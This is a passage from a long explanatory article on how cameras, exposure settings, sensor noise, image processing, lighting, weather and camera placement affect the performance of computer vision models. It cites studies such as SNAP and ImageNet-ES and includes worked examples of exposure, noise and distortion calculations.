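# Computer vision across cameras, lighting and weather: how performance changes and how developers prepare for it

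## How instruments, light and weather enter a perception system

A perception system is software that turns signals from cameras, microphones or other sensors into labels, positions, measurements or text. Cars use such systems to find pedestrians, hospitals use them to mark tumours in scans, and phones use them to recognise faces or transcribe speech. Most of them learn from examples. Developers collect recordings, and people attach the correct answers. A training procedure then adjusts the model, which is the part of the software that computes the output, until its output mostly agrees with those answers.

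A recording depends on its subject and on the capture conditions, which are the light, the weather and the instrument (the recording device with its settings and built-in processing). These conditions can change while the scene stays the same. The same pedestrian produces very different pixel values at noon and on a wet night, and a model trained only on noon images may miss the person at night.

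### From the street to the model's output

*Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), a simulation study, divides the path of the signal in a camera-based detection system into five stages, each of which can vary: the scene, the lens, the sensor, the image processing and the network that detects objects.

The camera records the pedestrian by reflected light. By day that light comes from the whole sky, but at night it comes from headlamps and street lamps, which are small, strong and directional. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) simulates night driving from the light source to the finished image. In such scenes a lamp can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark ground near it, a wider range than most sensors can capture in a single shot. Street lamps also vary in colour, so a grey coat may appear orange under one and bluish under another.

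Light from a pedestrian passes through air and the windscreen before it reaches the camera. Fog and rain scatter some of that light away and scatter other light into the camera, which reduces the contrast of the pedestrian's outline. The curve of the windscreen can also distort the image slightly.

The lens then focuses the light on the sensor, and an error in focus blurs outlines. The aperture, the opening that light passes through, controls how much gets in. Dust, scratches and reflections between the glass elements spread light from bright sources across the picture, an effect called flare. Liu and colleagues photographed a night street with a phone camera at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds and compared the results with simulated images. A cyclist in the photographs and a motorcyclist in the simulation became easier to see as the exposure lengthened, but at 40 milliseconds flare from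 the headlamps behind them covered much of both.

The sensor sits behind the lens and is a grid of tiny light receivers. Each receiver converts the photons that strike it into an electrical charge, and a circuit converts the charge into a number. The receivers cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, called the Bayer filter, covers them and each one measures a single colour. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with small pixels and a 16-millisecond exposure, large areas of a night scene yield only a few dozen photons per pixel. Chance variation in so small a count appears as noise. A longer exposure collects more light but causes more motion blur. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of driving videos, gives 1/40 of a second as a representative shutter speed for its night recordings, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 35 centimetres in that time.

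The image signal processor (ISP), a chip or program inside the camera, turns the sensor's raw recording into a finished image. It fills in the two colours that each pixel did not measure, reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) writes this as y = F(x), where x is the noisy raw recording, F the whole chain of processing and y the finished image, and notes that every stage of F can introduce distortions. Two cameras with the same lens and sensor can therefore produce different images of the same pedestrian, and a software update can change F even when the hardware stays the same.

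In the last stage, the model receives a grid of numbers and returns boxes around the objects it has detected, each with a score for how strongly the pixels match a category such as "pedestrian" or "car". Developers choose a threshold, and the system ignores boxes that score below it. A blurred or underexposed pedestrian often gets a lower score, and if that score falls below the threshold, the car behaves as if the pedestrian were not there.

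Individual cameras also differ from one another and change over time. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sorts the disturbances of car cameras into five groups: differences in manufacture, ageing, wear and dirt from use, the environment, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle, such as windscreen distortion or an unstable power supply. It gives each disturbance two or three example states, which makes 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible combinations within the respective groups. If disturbances from different groups can coincide, those numbers multiply to about 80 million situations, far more than any developer could record on the road.

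Systems that use other instruments have a similar chain. A voice passes through a room, a microphone and often a noise-suppression program before it reaches a speech recogniser. A tissue sample is stained and imaged by a slide scanner before a diagnostic model analyses it.

### Measures of performance

Researchers score the output differently for each task. When the model gives one label per image, they usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct.

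A measure of detection must count both misses and false alarms. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reports. Lowering the score threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the mean precision across a range of recall levels, so 100% means that the detector finds every object without a false alarm. Average precision also depends on what counts as a correct detection. On KITTI, a widely used set of street images from Karlsruhe, a detected car counts only if its box overlaps the true box by at least 70%.

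Some systems label every pixel, for instance as road, person or sky. To score them, researchers take each class and divide the number of pixels that both the model and the human labellers assigned to it by the number that either assigned to it. The average of these ratios over all classes is the mean intersection over union.

The false negative rate is the share of real cases that the system misses, such as undetected pedestrians. Speech recognition is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give a rate of 20%. Lower is better for both measures.

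### Distribution shift

Training keeps the error low on a finite set of examples, and the developer hopes for a similar error on new ones. Statistical theory can back that hope with a guarantee, under one condition. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give a standard form of it. If a training procedure picks one classifier from a finite set H, using n examples drawn independently from a single distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

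true error − training error ≤ √[ (log|H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n ]

where |H| is the number of classifiers in the set. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.023. A classifier that mislabels 1% of its training images would then mislabel at most about 3.3% of new ones. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings and need a more elaborate version, but the condition stays: the new images must come from the same distribution as the training images. A distribution here means how often each possible image turns up together with its correct answer.

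When the camera or weather changes, the data a vision system has to work on no longer has the same distribution as its training data. This is called distribution shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as p_train ≠ p_test. Researchers call data recorded under one set of conditions, such as one scanner or night driving, a domain. Kouw and Loog use the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The new scanner's calibration, vendor and settings make its images look different, so a system trained on other scanners' images performs poorly on them even though the patients' anatomy is the same.

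Without the guarantee, a model may still work well with a new camera if the images differ little. Kouw and Loog also give a bound on the error of a classifier that moves from one domain to another. It depends on two further quantities, which are how well the classifiers under consideration can tell the domains apart and how well any single classifier could do on both at once. A developer who has seen no data from the new camera cannot estimate either quantity.

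Developers usually set aside part of their recordings as a test set. If those recordings come from the same cameras and the same sunny weeks as the training images, the test does not show how the system performs with other cameras or in other weather. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) makes the more general point that scores on held-out test sets may not reflect reliability in the real world.

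Recent models that combine images and text can also perform worse when the images come from a new site. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classifier of this type on 20 batches of images from another site. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random tumour image above a random tumour-free one, fell by about 0.25 in every batch. That is half the range between guessing (0.5) and a perfect score (1). The drop reflects every difference between the sites, possibly including the patients, so it does not isolate the effect of the scanner.

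Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, class the move from day to night as covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images changes while the probability of each answer for a given image stays constant. This is a useful first approximation, but darkness can change that probability too. A nearly black patch on the road is usually a shadow by day, but at night a patch with identical pixels may be a person in dark clothes, because the camera no longer records the details that would distinguish the two.

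### Lost information and changed appearance

A completely black image and an image with a strong blue cast both differ greatly from ordinary training data, but only the blue one can still show a pedestrian. A developer can add blue-tinted images to the training set, and the model can learn to ignore the tint. Training on black images can't help it locate the pedestrian, because the pixels are the same whether the road is empty or full. To tell the two problems apart, developers can ask how well the best possible model would do with the same recordings. If it would do well, the training is at fault. Otherwise, the system needs better input from a longer exposure, a lamp or another sensor, or the car has to slow down.

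Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, altered KITTI images to imitate camera faults and ran six detectors on them. They note that software can easily recognise an entirely black or white image but can hardly recover the original. Changing the colours to imitate a failed Bayer filter left the outlines of the cars in place, but average precision for the four single-camera detectors fell from between 86% and 89% to below 10%. None of the four had trained on images with altered colours. Blur had a milder effect, but no detector reached 60% at a level where a person could still make out the vehicles.

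Those figures show how much a change of appearance can reduce a detector's performance, but not how much of that loss training would recover, because Ceccarelli and Secci did not retrain the detectors on altered colours. Newer detectors may also lose less. Scores can also mislead. When Ceccarelli and Secci gave a simulated self-driving car only black images, it still completed some of its runs on a straight road, because it drove ahead blindly and nothing was in the way.

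Real scenes often include areas that are too bright for the camera and areas that are too dark. On a night street, some pixels saturate, so everything above a certain brightness becomes the same white, while others catch too few photons to separate a coat from the background. Between those extremes, a pedestrian is dim and noisy but still visible. Training on night images can help a model use the detail that remains, but it cannot recover what was lost in the white and black areas, where the model can only guess from the surroundings.

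### Instrument and environment as reporting factors

Anyone who wants to use a model needs to know under which conditions its developers measured its performance, but in 2018 there was no standard place to find this information. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared this with the electronics industry, where datasheets describe how a component performs under different test conditions. The paper proposed releasing each model with a "model card" of one or two pages that breaks down results by relevant factors instead of giving a single average, a practice known as disaggregated evaluation.

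"Model Cards for Model Reporting" is best known for the first type of factor it lists, groups of people, such as those defined by age, gender or skin type. It also lists instrumentation and environment. A face detector's performance, for example, may depend on the camera's lens, image stabilisation and background blurring, and on settings such as aperture, shutter speed and ISO (sensitivity to light). Video and audio input also depend on the recording instrument and its settings. The paper notes that face detection is often less accurate in low light or humid air, and recommends specifications for different levels of light and humidity. It gave developers an early template for reporting performance by camera and lighting as well as by groups of people.

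The template is hard to apply without labeled test images, as its own example shows. Mitchell and colleagues' card for a smile detector listed camera type, lens type, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but it reported results only by gender and age because no public set of smile images had labels for the rest. Developers can break results down by these conditions only if someone recorded them when taking the test images.

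Published cards often leave these fields blank. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) took 48 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and sorted their text into an extended version of the 2018 template. They found that 15 cards (31.2%) had nothing on relevant factors, 27 (56.2%) had nothing on the factors used in evaluation, and 44 (91.7%) had no results for combinations of factors. These counts cover factors of every kind, and some of the models handle text, so the study gives no separate rate for cameras or lighting. The sample also favours good documentation, because Toma and colleagues chose popular models with cards of at least 1,000 words. Across Hugging Face as a whole, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67.04% of models had a card, with a median length of 238 words.

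## Light, exposure and sensor noise

Aperture, shutter speed and ISO determine how bright a photograph of a given scene is. Aperture and shutter speed control how much light reaches the sensor, and ISO controls how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's reading. Each setting also has a side effect, so two photographs of equal brightness can differ in sharpness and noise.

### Exposure

The f-number N of an aperture is the focal length of the lens divided by the diameter of the opening. A 50-millimetre lens with a 6.25-millimetre opening has an f-number of 8, written f/8. The amount of light depends on the area of the opening and is therefore proportional to 1/N², so a smaller f-number lets in more light. A wide opening also reduces the depth of field, the range of distances that look sharp. A camera focused on a nearby car may then blur a pedestrian farther away.

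Shutter speed is the time t for which the sensor collects light. Doubling it doubles the light. Exposure value combines aperture and shutter speed in one number:

EV = log₂(N² / t)

with t in seconds. At f/8 and 1/125 of a second, N²/t is 64 × 125 = 8,000 and the exposure value is 12.97. At f/5.6 and 1/250 of a second, N²/t is 31.36 × 250 = 7,840 and the exposure value is 12.94. The wider opening makes up for the shorter time, and the two photographs record the same light to within 2%. Even that difference comes from rounding, because the marking f/5.6 stands for an f-number of about 5.66.

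A higher exposure value means less light on the sensor. Each step of 1, called a stop, halves or doubles the light. Photographers' tables list an exposure value of about 15 for a sunny scene and about 5 for traffic at night, both at ISO 100. This ten-stop difference is a factor of 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000. A camera that needs an exposure of 1/1000 of a second by day would need about one second at night with the same aperture and ISO, long enough to blur moving cars into streaks.

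Raising the ISO only partly compensates for a lack of light. Doubling it doubles the brightness of the image, but the sensor collects no more photons, and most of the uncertainty in the photon count remains.

### Noise

The European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras (EMVA, 2021) gives a formula for the average number of photons that reach a pixel during an exposure. The number is the product of 50.34, the pixel's area (in square micrometres), the exposure time (in milliseconds), the wavelength (in micrometres) and the strength of the light on the sensor (in microwatts per square centimetre). A pixel 3 micrometres wide that receives weak green light of 0.1 microwatts per square centimetre for 10 milliseconds collects about 250 photons. If the sensor's efficiency is 60%, meaning that 60% of these photons release an electron, the pixel holds about 150 electrons at the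 end of the exposure.

This count varies by chance from one exposure to the next. If a pixel collects S electrons on average, the typical deviation is √S, which engineers call shot noise. The electronics add a second error, the read noise, with a typical size of r electrons. The two errors are independent, so their squares add up, and the total noise is √(S + r²). Dividing the signal by the noise gives

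signal-to-noise ratio = S / √(S + r²)

With a read noise of 3 electrons, a well-lit pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000 / √10,009, or about 100. A pixel that collects 100 electrons has a ratio of 100 / √109, or about 9.6, so its value is uncertain by roughly 10%.

Suppose a pedestrian's coat reflects 10% more light than the wall behind it. In good light, a pixel on the coat collects 1,000 more electrons than one on the wall, which is ten times the noise of a single pixel. In the dim scene, the difference is 10 electrons, about the same as the noise, so one pixel is no longer enough to distinguish coat from wall. A model can still combine pixels, and averaging over 100 pixels of coat raises the signal-to-noise ratio in the dim scene from 9.6 to about 96. Noise therefore interferes much less with detecting a nearby pedestrian than a distant one who covers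 only a few pixels.

In bright light, read noise hardly matters and the signal-to-noise ratio is close to √S, where S is the number of photons detected, so four times the light doubles the ratio. In very dim light, read noise dominates and the ratio falls in proportion to the light.

The formula also explains why photographs taken at a high ISO are grainier. At ISO 1600, a camera reaches the same brightness as at ISO 100 with a sixteenth of the light. The well-lit pixel would then collect 625 electrons, and its signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 100 to about 25.

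This model describes raw sensor readings. EMVA excludes cameras that process the image before the measurement, because steps such as noise reduction make the errors of neighbouring pixels depend on one another. Most perception models, however, receive a processed image, in which noise reduction has usually smoothed the grain and sometimes the texture of the coat.

### Motion blur

A longer exposure raises the signal-to-noise ratio, but only for things that keep still. Consider a car that crosses the road at 10 metres per second, 20 metres in front of the camera, during an exposure of 1/30 of a second. It travels 10 × 1/30 = 0.33 metres in that time. To convert this distance into pixels, engineers express the focal length in pixels, here 1,000, multiply it by the distance travelled and divide by the distance from the camera:

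1,000 × 0.33 / 20 ≈ 17 pixels

A pedestrian half a metre wide covers about 25 pixels at 20 metres, so a 17-pixel blur would erase most of the detail in an object that size. Someone walking across the camera's view at 1.5 metres per second blurs over only 2.5 pixels.

An exposure of 1/250 of a second cuts the car's blur to 2 pixels, but it also records about one eighth of the light. A pixel that collected 100 electrons now collects 12, and its signal-to-noise ratio drops from 9.6 to 2.6. Opening the aperture further, if the lens allows it, would recover some of the light but reduce depth of field. Most small cameras have a fixed aperture. At night, developers setting a car camera's exposure therefore have to accept some blur, some noise or both.

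### Clipping, dynamic range and flicker

A pixel can also receive too much light. *EMVA 1288 Overview*, by the camera maker Teledyne Vision Solutions, compares a pixel to a bucket that holds a limited number of electrons. When the bucket is full, the pixel saturates and detail is lost, which photographers call clipping. If sunlight saturates the pixels showing a white lorry and the sky behind it, those pixels all have the same value and the edge between the lorry and the sky disappears.

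Dynamic range is the ratio between the most light a pixel can record and the least it can detect. Baumer, a maker of industrial cameras, sets the lower limit where the signal equals the noise. With a read noise of 3 electrons, the formula above puts that limit at about 3.5 electrons. If the pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons, its dynamic range is about 2,800 to 1, or 11.5 stops. The night scene in which a lamp is 100,000 times as bright as the ground spans 16.6 stops, about five more than this pixel can record. An exposure that gives the ground 100 electrons per pixel would clip everything more than 100 times as bright as the ground. An exposure short enough to keep detail in the lamp would give the ground an average of only 0.1 electrons per pixel.

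*HDR4CV* (Hanji, Alam and colleagues, 2021) points out that benchmark images often vary little in lighting, and that methods with good scores on them have failed in real scenes with a high dynamic range.

LED lamps cause a different problem, which tends to be worse by day. Many switch on and off rapidly, and manufacturers control their brightness by changing how much of each cycle they stay on. People see a steady light above about 90 cycles per second, but a camera with a short exposure may capture only the dark part of the cycle. For example, a traffic light that runs at 100 cycles per second and is on for a quarter of each cycle is lit for 2.5 milliseconds, then dark for 7.5 milliseconds. A 1-millisecond exposure that starts at a random moment misses the light completely 65% of the time. If the camera takes exactly 25 pictures a second, every picture starts at the same point in the cycle,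 so the lamp can appear dark in frame after frame.

An exposure of 10 milliseconds would catch the same amount of light every time, but in sunshine it could clip much of the scene, and it would add motion blur. The guide *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?* from TIER IV, a developer of self-driving software, gives traffic light recognition as the typical example of a task affected by flicker. The task depends on colour, which cameras record but radar and laser scanners do not, and flicker makes it hard to tell which colour is lit.

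### Camera settings in training data

A model trained mostly on well-exposed photographs has had little chance to learn what dim or washed-out objects look like. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) examined 13 image collections used to train and test classifiers, detectors and vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text). The collections range from 10,000 images (VOC2007) to 747 million (COYO) and together list about 1.3 billion, of which 980 million were still available to download. Kotseruba and Tsotsos then read the metadata, which is the time and settings that a camera stores in the image file.

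The settings cluster around f-numbers of 2.8, 4, 5.6 and 8; ISO values of 100, 200 and 400; and shutter speeds of 1/125, 1/60 and 1/30 of a second. Of the photographs with metadata, 72% used fully or partly automatic exposure and 26% used manual exposure. Kotseruba and Tsotsos conclude from the exposure values that most pictures show well-lit rooms or outdoor scenes. Most of the pictures in ImageNet and COCO, the most common training sets for classification and detection, are more than a decade old.

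Only 44.7 million images, 3.3% of the total, had all three settings in their metadata. Four collections supplied about 95% of these images. Collections built from Flickr or Wikipedia kept the metadata for 30% to 60% of their images, while those built from general web pages kept it for 1% to 6%. The share was 3.8% for ImageNet. The survey therefore represents pictures posted to photography sites better than those on the rest of the web. It is still strong evidence that very dark and very bright images are rare in training data, since few people upload photographs that came out badly.

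### The SNAP experiment

To measure the effect of exposure itself, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed the same objects under many camera settings. They put a Canon camera on a tripod in a blacked-out room and arranged 100 scenes on a table with a grey cloth. Each scene had two to five objects of one type, with ten scenes for each of ten types: backpacks, ties, water bottles, cups, laptops, computer mice, remote controls, keyboards, mobile phones and comic books. Two LED panels lit each scene at 1,000 lux, like an overcast day, and at 10 lux, like twilight.

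At each light level the camera went through the combinations of 18 shutter speeds (from 1/4000 of a second to 30 seconds), seven ISO values (100 to 6400) and five apertures (f/5.6 to f/22). Kotseruba and Tsotsos discarded pictures in which more than 95% of the pixels were pure black or pure white, and kept 37,558. They then sorted these by brightness, using an exposure value that includes ISO:

EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

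The value closest to the camera's automatic setting was 11 at 1,000 lux and 5 at 10 lux. Pictures at these values have an offset of 0. An offset of −1 means half that brightness and +1 means double.

Of 23 image classifiers tested on the whole SNAP dataset, only two had a mean accuracy close to their ImageNet score, and the others lost between 10% and 50%. Much of this loss comes from the design of SNAP, which contains far more badly exposed pictures than ImageNet. On pictures within two stops of correct exposure, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or exceeded their ImageNet scores. Outside that range all 23 did worse, and they lost more accuracy on dark pictures than on bright ones.

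Large models trained on a lot of data lost the least accuracy. Every classifier with a mean accuracy above 80% had at least 200 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on at least 400 million images. One of them, a version of the ConvNeXt network pretrained on about two billion captioned web images, still labelled more than 70% of the pictures correctly when they were five stops too dark (almost black) or eight stops too bright (almost white). Its training included hardly any artificial changes to the images. Kotseruba and Tsotsos link its result to the wider range of exposures in its training data, but the models differed in size, data and training method, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

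The age of the training images also mattered. Most models trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the phones, and even the ConvNeXt model recognised only 53%, often mislabelling them as iPods. The phones in ImageNet are mostly flip phones and models with keys, so a better exposure would not have corrected these errors.

The 16 object detectors were more sensitive to exposure than the classifiers, and their results declined even within the well-exposed range. Kotseruba and Tsotsos scored them with a measure that combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. Missed objects made up most of the error, while the boxes stayed fairly accurate. The detectors did worse on bright pictures than on dark ones, while the classifiers did the opposite. The cause of this difference is unclear. Clipping removes detail from bright pictures that no amplification can restore, which would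 explain the detectors' loss, but it should hurt classifiers too.

### Different answers for nearly identical pictures

SNAP contains many pictures of the same scene with the same brightness but different camera settings. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped these pictures and calculated how much each model's score varied within a group. They counted a group as inconsistent if the standard deviation of the score was larger than its mean. More than 20% of the groups were inconsistent for some classifiers, and nearly 10% were for the five best. The inconsistency also appeared in well-exposed pictures.

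This measure misses milder inconsistency. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation exceeds the mean only if the model gets some pictures in the group right but fewer than about half, so a model that fails on one picture in five would count as consistent.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe the differences within a group as barely perceptible, but the pictures can differ considerably in noise. At equal brightness, a picture taken at ISO 6400 records 1/64 as much light as one taken at ISO 100. A pixel that collected 10,000 electrons would collect 156, and its signal-to-noise ratio would drop from 100 to 12. Depth of field also changes between f/5.6 and f/22. Some of the changed answers may therefore come from differences in grain and focus that a person would not notice in a scaled-down image. Whatever the cause, developers should vary ISO and aperture in their tests as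 well as check that the images are bright enough.

### Comparison with people

The 13 vision-language models answered two questions about each picture: what kind of object it showed and how many there were. They answered once in free text and once by choosing from a list. Forty-three people answered the same questions for 8,600 of the pictures. They sat in a dark room and saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a white screen. The short display was meant to limit the brain to a first pass over the image, which is closer to how most vision models work.

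Averaged over all exposures, people answered 66% of the questions correctly. Four models did at least as well, led by Qwen2-VL-7B with 77% and DeepSeek-VL-7B with 74%. On well-exposed pictures, however, people scored 89%, while the three best models scored between 77% and 80%. The human average was low because people could only guess once a picture was more than three stops too dark. On overexposed pictures, people remained accurate and did better than nearly all the models.

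The models' advantage in the dark is weak evidence of better vision. A picture that looks black on a monitor can still contain pixel values of 1, 2 and 3 on a scale that goes up to 255. A model receives those values directly and can use the pattern in them, but the differences are too faint for a person to see. Several models also lost points for long explanations, because the scoring counted an answer as wrong if it ignored the requested format. All 13 were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures do not cover the larger systems of 2026.

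Like the classifiers, the vision-language models gave inconsistent answers to pictures of equal brightness. DeepSeek-VL-7B was very consistent when it chose the object type from a list, but on the other questions it gave inconsistent answers for 10% to 20% of the groups of equally bright pictures. Qwen2-VL-7B was most consistent when it named the object in its own words. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that reliably names an object under changing settings will also count reliably.

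SNAP used one camera, two light levels and ten types of everyday object, all against a plain background. Kotseruba and Tsotsos say that phones and webcams would be more relevant in practice but are harder to control. Nothing in the scenes moved, so even a 30-second exposure caused no blur. The results therefore show the effects of brightness and noise without motion blur, the main disadvantage of a long exposure, so a shutter speed that works well in SNAP could be useless on a road.

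### ImageNet-ES

An earlier experiment was less realistic but more varied. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one under many camera settings, with the ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Half of the 2,000 pictures form a test set with 27 combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. These combinations span about 17 stops, so some photographs are almost entirely black or white.

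ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labelled 86.3% of the original test pictures correctly but only 50.2% of the photographs, averaged over the manual settings. The largest model in the study, DINOv2-g, fell from 94.7% to 79.6%. With the single best setting, ResNet-50 reached 80.1% and DINOv2-g 94.2%. Photographing a picture on a screen therefore reduces accuracy only slightly by itself, and most of the loss comes from the settings. With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 reached only 32.2%, whereas the models in SNAP did best near the automatic setting.

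Turning the lamps on or off also changed accuracy. With the camera settings held constant, the largest change was between 11.7 and 18.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

Software meant to flag unfamiliar images also failed. Baek and colleagues tested five methods that score how closely an image resembles the training data. The score should be low for photographs that the classifier gets wrong. The two oldest methods, one of which uses the classifier's highest probability as the score, came fairly close to doing this. ViM, a newer method and the best of the five at spotting unfamiliar kinds of object, gave high scores to many photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these errors.

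Baek and colleagues then tested whether further training helps. They trained ResNet-50 on the original pictures, with and without artificial changes beyond the cropping, resizing and flipping used in every version. They repeated this with half of the pictures replaced by photographs from the other half of ImageNet-ES, leaving out those too distorted to recognise.

| Additional training | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on artificially degraded pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
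|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With simple and strong artificial changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half replaced, with simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Half replaced, with simple and strong artificial changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

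Training on real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 percentage points without lowering it on the original pictures. Training with strong artificial changes raised accuracy on artificially degraded pictures by about the same amount but didn't improve it on the photographs. Combining the two gave lower accuracy on ImageNet-ES than using real photographs alone. Developers who want a model to work across camera settings should therefore train it on pictures taken with different settings, as digital changes to existing pictures may not be a substitute.

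Before this training, ResNet-50 was 36 points worse on the photographs than on the originals, and afterwards it was still 30 points worse. Training cannot close all of that gap, because the object is no longer visible in the darkest and brightest photographs. The training and test photographs came from the same camera, screen and room, so the experiment does not show whether the gain would carry over to another camera.

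Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen is a poor substitute for real objects. A screen produces its own light, so a lamp in the room adds reflections to the picture but casts no shadows on the objects pictured. A successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures, but Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) found in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* that print size and camera zoom alone changed accuracy considerably.

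## Changing the camera, scanner or microscope

SNAP and ImageNet-ES each varied the settings of a single camera. Replacing the camera also changes the image, even if the new one collects the same amount of light. It may have a different lens, sensor and image signal processor (ISP), and a car maker may mount it in a different place. Medical scanners differ in similar ways.

### Inside the image signal processor

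Most ISPs perform the following six steps, but camera makers choose their own methods, strengths and order.

Demosaicing estimates the two colours that each pixel doesn't measure. Under a Bayer filter, half the pixels measure green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. A simple method fills in a missing colour by averaging the nearest pixels that measured it. At the edge between a black coat with a red value of 20 and a white wall with a red value of 200, this gives 110, which is wrong for both and can leave a coloured fringe along the coat. Better methods detect edges and average along them, but fine stripes can still produce false colours.

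White balance removes the tint of the light. If a grey wall under a street lamp has values of 50 for red, 100 for green and 80 for blue, the ISP can make it grey again by multiplying red by 2 and blue by 1.25. But the ISP has to estimate the lamp's tint, and some ISPs do this on the assumption that the colours in a scene average to grey. If a red lorry fills half the picture, these ISPs reduce red everywhere, and a grey coat beside the lorry looks blue-green.

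Noise reduction averages neighbouring pixels. Averaging each pixel with the eight around it cuts random noise to a third, but it also cuts the contrast of a one-pixel-wide line to a third, because only three of the nine pixels lie on the line. Many ISPs therefore average only pixels with similar values, which preserves strong edges but can erase faint texture.

Tone mapping fits the sensor's range into the 256 brightness levels of a standard picture. A typical curve is

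output = 255 × x^(1/2.2)

where x is the recorded light as a share of the maximum. Two dark surfaces at 1% and 2% of the maximum come out at 31 and 43. Without the curve they would be at 3 and 5, so the curve makes it easier to tell a dark coat from a dark background. In bright areas it has the opposite effect: surfaces at 90% and 100% end up 12 levels apart instead of about 25. Some cameras use a different curve for each part of the picture, and the value of the coat then depends on what is next to it.

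Sharpening exaggerates edges. The image signal processor (ISP) blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts it from the original and adds the difference back to the original. Where pixel values jump from 100 to 150, a three-pixel blur changes the two pixels beside the edge to about 117 and 133. Adding back the full difference makes them 83 and 167, so a pedestrian's outline gains a dark rim on one side and a bright rim on the other.

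Compression makes the file smaller. JPEG, the most common format, divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds each pattern's strength to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 5, strengths of 9 and 14 become 10 and 15. With a step of 20, they become 0 and 20, so the first pattern disappears.

Each step in a camera's image processing works on the output of the one before, so a small difference can grow. For instance, if one camera removes less noise than another, its sharpening step amplifies the remaining grain.

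### Lens distortion and resolution

Wide-angle lenses often pull points towards the centre of the image, most strongly near the edges. A common approximation is

r′ = r × (1 + k × r²)

where r is the point's correct distance from the centre, measured in focal lengths, r′ is its actual distance and k is a constant for the lens. With k = −0.2 and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point that belongs 600 pixels from the centre appears at 557, while one at 100 pixels moves by only 0.2. A straight lamp post near the edge of the picture therefore looks bent. Software can reverse the shift if it has the right value of k, but it must stretch the edges of the picture to do so, which blurs them.

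Resolution and field of view determine how many pixels an object covers. For an image W pixels wide with a field of view of φ degrees, the focal length in pixels is

f = (W / 2) / tan(φ / 2)

A camera that produces images 1,280 pixels wide has a focal length of 1,005 pixels if its horizontal field of view is 65°, and 640 pixels if it is 90°. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away is 34 pixels tall in the 65° image and 22 pixels tall in the 90° image. A model that learned to judge distance by size from the 65° camera would estimate that the pedestrian in the 90° image is about 79 metres away.

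### Camera position on a vehicle

The camera's height and tilt also affect distance estimates. On a flat road, a point that appears y pixels below the horizon is f × h / y away, where f is the focal length in pixels and h is the camera's height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a point 30 pixels below the horizon is 50 metres away. On a van with the camera at 2 metres, the same pixel shows a point 67 metres away. Tilting the camera by one degree shifts the picture by about 17 pixels, so a model still using the old angle would place the first point at 32 metres if the camera tilted up, or 120 metres if it tilted down.

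*Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Birds Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer and colleagues, 2023) examines models that turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. Small changes in the camera's height, position or angle caused large drops in performance.

Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, measured the effect of camera layout with everything else held constant. They replayed 115 half-minute scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and recorded each one with 14 camera rigs (sets of cameras on a vehicle), which produced 724,500 images. The basic rig has eight cameras with a 65° field of view on an SUV. Five variants each change only the cameras' directions, positions, field of view (to 90°) or number (to six or ten). The other eight rigs imitate layouts for SUVs, sports cars, a fire engine and a heavy lorry,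 and range from four 120° cameras to ten 75° ones.

Bader and colleagues trained four detectors, BEVFusion, BEVDet, PETR and Fast-BEV, on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. They scored them by mean average precision, which is the average precision across nine types of object, and expressed the change as

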